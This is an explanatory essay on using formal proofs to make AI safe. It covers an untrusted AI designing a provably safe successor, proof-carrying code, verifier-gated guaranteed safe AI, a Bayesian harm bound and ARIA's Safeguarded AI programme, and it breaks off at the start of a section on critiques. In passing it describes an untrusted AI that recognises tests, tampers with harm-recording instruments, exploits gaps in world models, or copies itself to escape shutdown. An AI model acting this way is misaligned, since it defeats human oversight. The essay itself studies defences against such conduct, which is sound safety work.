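# Using an AI to design provably safe AI, and what formal proofs can establish about learned systems

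## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Formal verification means proving mathematically that hardware or software meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long used it on chip designs and critical software. Some AI safety researchers want to extend it to AI itself and have an AI do most of the work. An AI system that people do not fully trust would design a new AI system and write the proof that the design is safe.

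Under the proposal, people pick one condition that the new system must never break, such as not harming humans, and write it in a formal language. They give it to the designer, an AI that is good enough at AI research to design a successor but whose goals may differ from theirs. The designer returns an architecture for the new system and a proof that anything built to that architecture satisfies the condition. People build the system only if a small program, the proof checker, accepts the proof. Otherwise, they discard the design or ask for another.

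The condition is deliberately minimal. The proof has to cover only the new system's safety, which would be too dangerous to test through use. People can find out whether the system is useful by using it. The designer also doesn't have to prove that the system has good values, which would require someone to define good values first.

In principle, the proposal can work without anyone trusting the designer, because a proof is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds a programme on this fact.

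### Why give the job to an AI

AI systems already do a good deal of AI research. The most detailed outside study of how much is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

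The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if one includes models from other laboratories. Outsiders cannot rework the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also did not yet have the designer in the scenario, an AI that could produce a successor on its own. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though staff described "signs of life".

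In its assessment, METR distinguished well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, from messy ones. Writing a formal proof is about as well specified as a task can get, because a program grades the proof and leaves no room for opinion. So the plan requires the designer to have the kind of skill that seems to be improving fastest.

Methods for making such an AI trustworthy are less developed. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately, and that models could sometimes tell when they were being tested. The AI could therefore pass every test either because it has good intentions or because it recognised the tests.

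That leaves the option of using its work without trusting it. The researcher Carl Shulman defended a general version of this idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. The host asked whether his hopes depended on human researchers having been able to solve alignment alone. Shulman said no, because people can confirm far more than they can do themselves. He was thinking of experiments, such as telling an AI to break into an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, the attack worked, even if nobody understands how. The result of checking a proof is just as easy to read, however obscure the proof is. A proof also covers more than an experiment, which covers only the cases that somebody tried.

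### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification is a requirement written in a formal language, which makes it possible to prove that a system meets it. For a program that sorts a list, the specification might be that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the input. Both conditions are necessary. Without the second, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

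A formal proof is a sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom, an assumption of the theorem, or the result of applying one of a fixed set of rules to earlier lines. A typical rule allows the line B if A and "A implies B" appear earlier. A proof checker confirms that each line is justified in one of these ways. People and AI systems write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, and the part of a proof assistant that checks the proof is called the kernel.

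A machine-checked proof differs from a convincing argument in prose, even a mathematical one. Prose leaves out steps, and readers fill them in from their own sense of what is obvious. That works well enough between honest colleagues, but an author who is cleverer than the readers and may want to mislead them can put a false step where they tend not to look. A proof checker treats every gap as an error, however small the gap or plausible the text around it. As Wasil and colleagues note, developers can verify even formal arguments that have become too complicated for them to understand.

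The checker has to be sound, which means that it never accepts a claim as proved unless the claim follows from the premises. A sound checker may still reject a safe design, because the designer failed to find a proof or made a mistake in writing it. Even a checker that rejected everything would be sound, though it would be useless. Soundness suits the plan because wrongly accepting a design could do much more harm than the delay caused by wrongly rejecting one.

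People can check proofs they could never have found, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and puts the size of a working checker at 300 lines of Python. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten possible moves at each. A blind search faces 10^50 sequences of moves, while checking the finished proof takes 50 small inspections. Real provers, human or artificial, use ingenuity to avoid searching blindly, but checking requires none. In first-order logic, a standard language for formal mathematics, checking a given proof is a routine computation, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists.

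The trusted base is everything that must still be right for the checker's acceptance of a proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the checker, the computer that runs it, and the specification, which might not capture what its writers intended. If the theorem is about a machine or the world, the trusted base also includes the mathematical description of that machine or world. The approach is attractive because neither the designer nor the proof has to be trusted, but the checker is the only part of the trusted base that is sure to be small.

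### Proof-carrying code

The arrangement comes from research on operating systems. In 1996, Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* addressed how an operating system's core could decide whether to run a program from an untrusted source. A cryptographic signature would show who wrote the program but not whether it was safe, since even trusted authors make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith. The paper proposed that the source send a proof of the program's safety along with the program.

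Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* set out the general method in 1997. The consumer, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy. The policy lists the permitted operations and the conditions under which each is safe, and states what must hold when the code starts and when it returns control. The producer, who wrote the code, must prove that it complies.

The link between code and proof is a formula, the verification condition, which a simple procedure computes by working through the program's instructions. Each instruction that reads memory adds the demand that the address be valid. Each branch splits the formula into two cases, and the final return adds whatever the policy requires at the end. For loops, the producer has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Necula proved that if the formula has a proof, the program reads only valid memory locations and, if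 it finishes at all, finishes in a state that the policy allows. (The clause "if it finishes" is worth noticing. In his main example, a program that runs for ever can pass.)

The producer computes this formula in order to prove it. The consumer computes it again from the code it received, then checks that the enclosed proof proves exactly that formula. This step is essential when the producer is untrusted, because the producer could otherwise attach a valid proof of something easier. It also protects against tampering, since altering the code or the proof in transit will usually cause a rejection, and in the few cases where the check still succeeds, the code is still safe.

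The trials were small and encouraging. One used a hand-tuned assembly routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Another used a set of packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network messages an application receives. The filters were also hand-tuned assembly code, so they ran ten times faster than equivalents in the usual interpreted language. The same checker worked for both trials with only the rules changed, and its core could fit in a couple of pages of code. In the full version of the logical framework that Necula used, checking could take exponential time in the worst case, so he worked in a restricted fragment that avoids the problem.

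The weak point was finding the proofs. Necula doubted that proving programs safe one by one would scale to realistically large programs. He named the discovery of loop invariants as the main obstacle and hoped that compilers would generate proofs as they translated code. The plan for a designer AI replaces the code producer with a much stronger prover, but it also requires proving a much harder property than memory safety, which can be specified exactly because the people who write an operating system decide what counts as a valid memory address.

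### What a proof can be about

The phrase "provably safe AI" covers claims about three different objects: an architecture, a particular set of trained weights, and a whole system in its surroundings. Wasil and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating formal arguments about a finished model's internals from designs that have a guarantee built in from the start.

Take a pump that gives a patient a painkiller once an hour. A neural network reads the patient's vital signs, x, and outputs a number, n(x). Before that number reaches the motor, a line of ordinary code turns it into the dose in milligrams:

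d(x) = min(max(n(x), 0), 10)

The dose always lies between 0 and 10. Whatever n(x) is, max(n(x), 0) is at least 0. The smaller of that number and 10 is at most 10, and it is at least 0 because both numbers are. This proof doesn't use the network's weights, so the theorem is about the architecture and holds for every set of weights, including random ones and ones an adversary chose.

Even this proof depends on the trusted base. It treats n(x) as a real number, but computer arithmetic can also produce "not a number", for instance after dividing zero by zero. If the formula is typed into Python exactly as it stands, an input of "not a number" produces a dose of "not a number", and the theorem does not cover what the motor does then.

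Now suppose the hospital also wants the pump to stop whenever the patient's breathing falls below eight breaths a minute. The formula for d(x) does not ensure this. The pump has this property only if n(x) is zero or less for every such x, which depends on the weights that training produced. Networks with the same architecture but different weights can differ in whether they have the property, so someone has to redo the proof after any retraining. Such proofs belong to the field of neural network verification. An engineer could instead add a line of code that sets the dose to zero when breathing is that slow. The architecture would then guarantee the property for any weights, provided the sensor is right.

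Neither theorem is about the patient. Suppose that more than 25 milligrams of the drug in the body is dangerous, and that a fraction r of the drug remains after an hour. If a is the amount just after one hourly dose and d is the next dose, the amount just after that next dose is r·a + d. If the patient starts with none of the drug and each dose is at most 10 milligrams, the total can never exceed 10/(1 − r). A patient who clears half the drug each hour has r = 0.5 and stays below 20 milligrams. A patient with failing kidneys might have r = 0.8. If the pump gives that patient the full dose every hour, the amounts after the first four doses are 10, 18, 24.4 and 29.5 milligrams, so the fourth dose takes the patient above the 25-milligram limit even though every dose satisfies the theorem about the architecture.

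A proof that rules out the overdose must assume that r is at most 0.6, which is a claim about kidneys. The equation for the drug level is a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. It is part of the trusted base because the proof relies on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes working at this level, with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that connects them. It argues that AI may soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and that experimental tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in such a system.

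Overdose is also just one way to harm a patient. A pump that never delivers anything satisfies the bounds on the dose and the drug level, but leaves the patient in pain. The designer in the scenario faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. It hands over an architecture, but "do not harm humans" is a condition on what happens to people, so the proof has to include a model of people.

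## The case for demanding proofs from an AI that is not trusted

Supporters of the plan know how hard it would be to prove anything about harm to people, but they want proofs because most other evidence an untrusted AI could offer becomes less convincing as the AI gets smarter. A good argument from a mediocre author is some evidence for its conclusion, but a superintelligence could argue just as well for a false claim. Proofs stay convincing however smart the AI is, because even the most powerful AI, as Tegmark and Omohundro put it, "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem".

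### A world that runs only proven code

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, designed their programme for a world in which some AI systems are hostile and hack at least as well as the best people. In their programme, AI systems first discover useful algorithms and knowledge, much as they do now, and then rewrite those discoveries as proof-carrying code. Finally, a global industry standard requires chips and operating systems to reject any code that lacks a valid proof, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater. People control the specifications, with AI help. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

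The last step goes far beyond Necula's scheme, in which a single operating system protected itself. Anyone whose program failed the check could still run it on another machine. Tegmark and Omohundro want no machine to run a program that hasn't passed such a check. They describe terrorists who ask an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, and failure to provide one at any of these points would stop the plot.

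Checks in hardware would also cover AI models whose weights anyone can download. Developers usually make a model safer by training it further, but someone with the weights can undo that training. An anonymous hacker turned one open chatbot into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. A chip that required a proof would stop such a model however its users had modified it.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AI, and they base this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that, because computers have finitely many states, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find it.

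The inference is correct for a finite machine, because if the machine can never enter a bad state, a list of every state it can reach is a proof. But a memory of 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Some true safety properties may have no proof short enough to write down, so a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the machine has a flaw. A cautious person would still want a proof, because without one, safety depends on there being no flaw or on no adversary having found one.

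The path also needs AI that writes proofs quickly and on a large scale. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro could point only to a trend toward such AI. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. They expected more progress from AI that splits a theorem into smaller ones, which shrinks the search. If each step is a choice between two moves, splitting a 40-step proof into two 20-step proofs cuts the number of possible sequences from about a trillion to about two million.

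#### Why the deployed systems would mostly not be neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. Language models look too messy inside to verify, but Tegmark and Omohundro think nobody needs to deploy them. They attribute the success of neural networks to the way they learn. A small change to a network's weights makes a small change to its output, so training can improve it in small steps, whereas a search through all possible Python programs can't proceed this way. They argue that this advantage no longer matters once training has found a good algorithm, because ordinary code could run the same algorithm on the same chips, perhaps more efficiently.

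If they are right, the designer's task becomes much more like Necula's. The designer would prove things about code, which has a structure that a proof can follow, rather than about billions of weights. This works only if an AI can turn what a large network has learned into code. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI able to do this for its own knowledge might already have to be as intelligent as a human, which could be too late, so they also consider having a second AI extract the algorithm from the first one's weights.

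#### Specifications that are easier than "do not harm humans"

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that there is plenty of useful work to do before anyone has to write "don't drive humanity extinct" in a formal language, which people often object is impossible. A formal specification can require that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials, or that a privacy protocol reveals only certain facts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds the examples of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Each would make a powerful AI harder to steal or misuse, and would give provers practice on real systems.

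One of their examples shows how much even an easy specification leaves out. For 15 years, they report, the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system with that code could still satisfy the rule about valid credentials. The rule also wouldn't constrain an AI that already has permission to be on the computer. The reply therefore makes a good case for starting now on problems where the specification is clear, but it doesn't show whether this work will lead to a constraint on what a powerful AI does with the access people give it.

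### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a wider family of approaches. It allows guarantees that fall short of proof and systems that contain neural networks.

A guarantee in this family is a statement about three things. The policy, π, is the rule the AI uses to choose each action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model, m, describes what may happen after each action in each state of the world. The safety specification, ψ, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For the painkiller pump, ψ(π, m) might be the probability that the amount of drug in the patient's body goes above 25 milligrams within a year. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system passes if the result is in a range that society has agreed to accept.

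Bridge building offers a comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Testing alone gives weaker assurance. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Even good test results can become unreliable when conditions change. A driverless car that covers a million miles safely probably has a low failure rate on those roads, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. A world model at least states the assumption about other drivers explicitly, so a regulator can find it and dispute it.

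The framework grades each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The verifier's scale runs from no guarantee at all to a proof that people can read:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, which makes systems comparable |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
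| 4 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, looking only at the outputs |
| 5 | Does the same but also looks at the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples so that it would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Combines that eventual coverage with a search guided by internal states |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is never too low, including proofs that the probability is zero |
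| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. It considers level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand the checker and not the proof. A proof from the designer would belong at level 9.

World models can be ranked on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, only the assumptions in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator that has learned to imitate the world. Higher levels include causal models that human experts have fully audited and, above those, models formally verified against the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. The proof that the pump's hourly dose lies between 0 and 10 milligrams is at level 5 because it holds whatever happens in the patient's body.

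Level 7, the top of the scale for specifications, is a complete account of everything humans might want in any situation. "Do not harm humans" seems to belong at level 6, among comprehensive safety properties that take substantial effort to express formally. Most of today's formal specifications are at level 3, which covers limited properties that are fairly easy to write down.

The scales are useful because a high grade on one can hide a low grade on another. A level 9 proof that a robot is harmless inside a level 1 simulator only covers the robot's behavior in that simulator. If the simulator is wrong about what a fall does to an elderly person, the proof doesn't guarantee that the robot is harmless to real people.

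#### The gatekeeper

A guaranteed safe AI never acts on the world directly, because a verifier has to approve its outputs. The verifier can either certify the whole system before anyone uses it or check each action the system proposes. Checking actions is often easier. Certifying the pump's network requires showing that it behaves well on every possible set of vital signs, while checking a proposed dose only requires showing that the dose is safe for this patient now. The verifier can check doses without understanding the network, and the check works equally well if the network is hostile.

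People can also limit how long an approval lasts. The verifier might approve a system for one day, after which the system stops or hands over to a simple backup unless the verifier approves another day. Predicting one day is easier than predicting a decade. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also recommends watching for signs that the world model is failing, since every approval depends on that model.

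The AI that designs a system need not also prove it safe. The paper sketches a separate prover that learns only from mathematics and computer science, and whose only possible action is to add checked facts to a library. Such an AI could become an expert at proofs while knowing little about people or how to manipulate them. Using it would leave fewer jobs to the designer, the least trustworthy system in the arrangement.

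The paper also claims political advantages. Outsiders can read and dispute a specification, but not a company's private training procedure. Rival countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as some nuclear treaties rely on verification. The cost per system should also fall, because developers can reuse a good specification but have to repeat thorough tests for every new model.

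They nevertheless recommend a portfolio that includes ordinary testing. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which an international group of researchers drew up in 2025, also favours defence in layers. It treats safety by design as part of developing trustworthy systems, alongside research on assessing risks and on controlling systems after release.

### Models that are vague but never wrong

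No model of a patient will be exact, and a model of a whole society will be much less accurate. The framework still works if the model is sound, which means that it overapproximates reality by allowing everything that could happen and perhaps much that couldn't. For each state and action, the model gives a set of possible outcomes, and the verifier has to confirm that the specification holds for all of them.

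Suppose the hospital wants to raise the pump's maximum hourly dose from 10 to 12 milligrams. One engineer uses a precise model in which exactly half the drug remains after an hour. In that model the level cannot exceed 12/(1 − 0.5) = 24 milligrams, so the engineer can prove that it stays below the danger line of 25. But if 60% of the drug remains in some patient, the fourth full dose brings the level to 26.1 milligrams, which is an overdose even though the proof is valid for the model.

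A second engineer uses a vaguer model, in which anything from 20% to 60% of the drug may remain and the figure may change from hour to hour. This model is too imprecise for useful forecasting. If the body contains 20 milligrams now, the model predicts only that the level after another 10-milligram dose will be between 14 and 22. But it is the better model for safety. At 12 milligrams an hour, the highest possible level is 12/(1 − 0.6) = 30, so the proof fails, as it should. At 10 milligrams an hour, the highest possible level is exactly 25, so the proof succeeds for every patient in the range.

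The same method works for people whose behaviour nobody can predict. Suppose a nurse may add up to 2 milligrams by hand each hour. The second engineer doesn't have to predict how much the nurse will add. The model allows any amount from 0 to 2, and the proof succeeds once the pump's own maximum is lowered to 8 milligrams, because (8 + 2)/(1 − 0.6) is 25. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes treating human behaviour this way, as a set of possibilities without probabilities, because an accurate and readable model of a human being may be too hard to build.

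A vague model of the patient can force the dose too low to help. If up to 80% of the drug might remain after an hour, the dose has to come down to 5 milligrams an hour. A patient who actually clears half the drug each hour will then never have more than 10 milligrams in the body, which may not be enough to stop the pain. If the engineers can't rule out that all of the drug remains, no constant dose can be proved safe indefinitely. Similarly, a model of human society that allowed everything people might conceivably do could leave inaction as the only plan a powerful AI could prove safe.

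The world model's soundness may also be uncertain. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. This is another reason to approve policies for only short periods.

Some people object that the world is too complicated to model at all. Proponents of safety proofs reply that an AI would need an accurate picture of the world to carry out an elaborate plan against humanity, so if the danger is real, good enough models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because a proof of safety has to rule out every harmful route, while a plan needs only one that works. Their stronger argument is that every safety method relies on some beliefs about the world, and theirs makes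 people write those beliefs down.

### A bound on the probability of harm

In the pump example, someone had to decide in advance that between 20% and 60% of the drug remains. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to obtain the set of possibilities from data. They consider several theories about the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If all the theories fit the data equally well, people can calculate how likely an action is to cause harm under each theory and use the highest probability. The true probability can't be higher, because one of the theories is correct.

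Theories differ in plausibility, and there is always some far-fetched theory on which a harmless action ends in disaster. The guard has to ignore the far-fetched theories without ever ignoring the true one. In the paper, each theory i starts with a prior weight P(i), and the weights add up to 1. After each observation, Bayes' rule raises the weights of theories that predicted it well and lowers the others. The current weight of theory i is w(i), and h(i) is the probability of harm that it assigns to a proposed action. The true theory is i*.

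Even the true theory will sometimes assign a low probability to what is observed, so w(i*) can fall by bad luck. But Bengio and colleagues use a result that limits how far. For any small number δ, the probability is at least 1 − δ that w(i*) never falls below δ·P(i*), however long the observations continue. This holds because 1/w(i*) does not rise on average. They compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect to profit. If such a price had more than a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling when it did.

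A bound on harm follows in one line. Multiply and divide h(i*) by w(i*), then replace the numerator with the largest value it takes for any theory:

h(i*) = w(i*)·h(i*) / w(i*) ≤ max over i of [w(i)·h(i)] / (δ·P(i*))

This bound is usually too loose to use, so the paper gives a tighter one. It ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ·P(i*), the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability given by any theory on the list.

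Suppose an action has a 0.1%, 0.2% or 60% chance of causing harm under three theories with weights of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.12%, which looks acceptable. If the true theory had a prior weight of one in a thousand and people want 99% confidence, then δ is 0.01 and α must be just under 0.00001. The third theory's weight is above α, so it is on the list and the bound is 60%. A guard with a limit of 1% would block the action. The looser formula gives a bound of 90, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

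When the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory eventually outweighs all the others, and consulting the single theory with the highest w(i)·h(i) is enough. The theorem guarantees that this happens with enough data but doesn't establish how much data is needed. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an AI whose own actions change what it sees next.

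Both results assume that the true theory is on the list from the start, with a prior weight above zero. The list can be infinite but must be countable. The weights must be exact, and people must have defined harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. Choosing α safely also requires a lower bound on the true theory's prior weight, even though nobody can identify that theory.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guards in a small simulated game. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and each action pays a random reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 possible theories, which start with equal prior weight. The researchers ran 10,000 games for the different guards and limits.

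The theorem applies only when α is near zero, and there the guard blocked almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. With α near 1, it blocked very little, and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed much like a plain guard that uses the weighted average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. A limit on the risk of each single action can also mislead. A guard that was given the true theory and allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of harm still allowed many explosions, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion about 93% of the time.

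The bound can still help when an untrusted AI might tamper with the instrument that records harm. The theories "the variable is 1 when harm occurs" and "the variable is 1 when the instrument records harm" make identical predictions until someone tampers with the instrument, so earlier data can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, both very probably stay on the list until then. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, a guard that acts on the worst prediction can refuse even the first attempt.

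Nobody can compute exact weights over a rich set of theories, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them. This would bring back some of the problems that proofs were meant to avoid, and they ask how anyone could be sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a practical test of these ideas. The programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million. The programme's aims have changed a good deal since it began.

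*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's original plan. David Dalrymple, a software engineer and co-lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was then the programme's director. He wanted to build a gatekeeper and demonstrate it on something valuable, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing clinical trials. Advanced AI, treated as a black box, would search for the proofs, and a formally verified checker would examine them. AI systems of about human ability would help experts write the world models, which people would audit. One sample specification required a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

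Each part of the programme was meant to answer a different group of sceptics. One would build tools for specifying safety in the real world, which some people doubted anyone could do. Another would train AI controllers with guarantees, because some thought such systems could never compete. The last would put a gatekeeper into real use, because others expected it to be ignored in the economy.

The hope behind the plan was for international agreement. Dalrymple used a simplified game-theoretic model to argue that the main players could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. They would have to expect the restraint to last less than about 15 years, and the restricted AI would have to deliver more than about 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. The plan was still on course in April 2025. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding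 to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British teams were starting work on quantitative guarantees for applications.

By November ARIA had cancelled the part that would have trained the controllers, shortly before applications closed. In an interview that month, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He no longer thought a special team to develop the necessary AI skills was worth the money, because he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of those skills soon. ARIA later also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, saying that events had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

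Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* replaced the original plan of the same title in May 2026. Ammann had taken over as director, and Dalrymple had become an adviser. She moved the £18 million for the cancelled part into tools for formal modelling and proof, and gave up on early international agreement about gatekeepers because she thought it too unlikely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to build verified software and other critical systems.

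The tools still follow the logic of the original plan. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams of mathematicians and computer scientists who are designing languages for world models, specifications and proofs, with the goal of soundly overapproximating many kinds of real system. The applications have changed more, and ARIA is now giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

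More teams can apply under a rolling call, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page is for security-critical software whose main properties have machine-checked proofs. Applicants must state their assumptions and the kinds of attacker they have in mind. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each verified system. The attacks are a sensible addition because they can expose a bad assumption that a proof checker would never detect.

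The programme has moved away from a gatekeeper for powerful AI and towards the easier specifications that Tegmark and Omohundro recommended starting with. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of getting everyone to agree. It stopped before anyone had built the gatekeeper it planned, so the change is little evidence of whether one could work.

Ammann's plan also qualifies the claim that an author's motives don't matter. She expects AI agents to help without anyone having to trust them blindly, but writes that how much people can get from them "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". Checking a proof protects people from a dishonest one, as supporters argue, but in ARIA's scheme AI agents also help write the world models and specifications, and no checker can tell whether those mean what people want. Ammann expects trust to concentrate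 in this work as AI takes over the proofs. Part of the money therefore goes to tools that look for hidden assumptions and odd cases, so that a small group of people can audit the work of many agents.

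## The case against relying on formal proof

Critics had already identified the world models and specifications, where Ammann now expects trust to concentrate, as the plan's weak point. Andrew Dickson made the most systematic case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), where he listed five limitations and concluded that, in the near term, proofs would not give strong guarantees against the AI threats people worry about most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, made a similar argument in a talk that year. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies to both and concedes some of their points.

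### Proofs about symbols

Dickson's first limitation is that a proof applies only to a system of symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed. The guarantee didn't cover the descent, and the computer could still have failed because of a short circuit or a bad transistor. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

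Dickson's broader claim, that no engineered system anywhere came with a proof about its physical behaviour, is too strong. In 2015 researchers published proofs about ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, using equations for how aircraft move. But their proofs covered only part of what the system has to do, and they assumed that the planes respond correctly to its advice and don't break down. So the example supports Dickson's more careful claim that such guarantees concern a simplified version of the world.

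Ammann accepts this, but argues that a simplified model can leave out most of the fine detail and still be sound if it allows for everything that might happen. She mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, and three imaginary springs were a good enough substitute. She admits that nobody had a certified bound on the error of those springs. A robot can misjudge one ball in twenty and still win the match, so its success is weak evidence that crude models can support proofs.

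Her other answer is to watch the system while it runs. If the observations stop matching the model, a cautious backup takes over. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on her post, called such monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That isn't quite fair, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. But monitoring only works if it detects the mismatch before the harm is done and there is a safe backup to switch to.

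Ammann describes one arrangement in which both conditions hold. An untrusted advanced controller runs alongside a simple backup. The verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead to confirm that the backup could still bring the system to safety, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

The painkiller pump's backup could be to withhold the dose. Suppose the pump can measure how much of the drug is in the body. Before each dose, it adds the proposed dose to the current level and withholds the dose if the total is above 25 milligrams. For the patient with failing kidneys, who keeps 80% of the drug each hour, the first three full doses pass. The fourth would bring the level to 29.5 milligrams, so the pump withholds it. The proof requires no advance knowledge of the patient's kidneys, only an accurate sensor and the assumption that the amount of drug in the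 body doesn't rise without a dose.

A series of short guarantees can protect someone indefinitely, which is a good reply to Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods. This works for the pump because stopping it can't cause an overdose. Switching off an AI doesn't give the same protection if the AI has already copied itself to other computers.

The first limitation is harder to overcome when the designer is untrusted. Omohundro replied to Hatfield-Dodds that every engineering discipline already copes with a complicated world by building things that its models describe well. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong assurance that a chip will behave as intended. But those rules come from people who wanted their chips to work. An engineer who secretly wanted a bridge to fall could look for a design that obeys every rule in the handbook but fails in a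 way its writers never considered, and a proof that the design complies with the handbook would not rule out that failure.

This has happened by accident in computer memory. Programmers treat each bit as independent of its neighbours, but in many memory chips a program that repeatedly reads the same cells can flip bits nearby. Attackers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, to get around protections that were correct in the usual model of the machine. The first limitation therefore narrows the plan considerably. A proof about a physical system needs a model that remains sound when a clever adversary is looking for its gaps, a higher standard than ordinary engineering has had to meet.

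### Viruses, bodies and missing data

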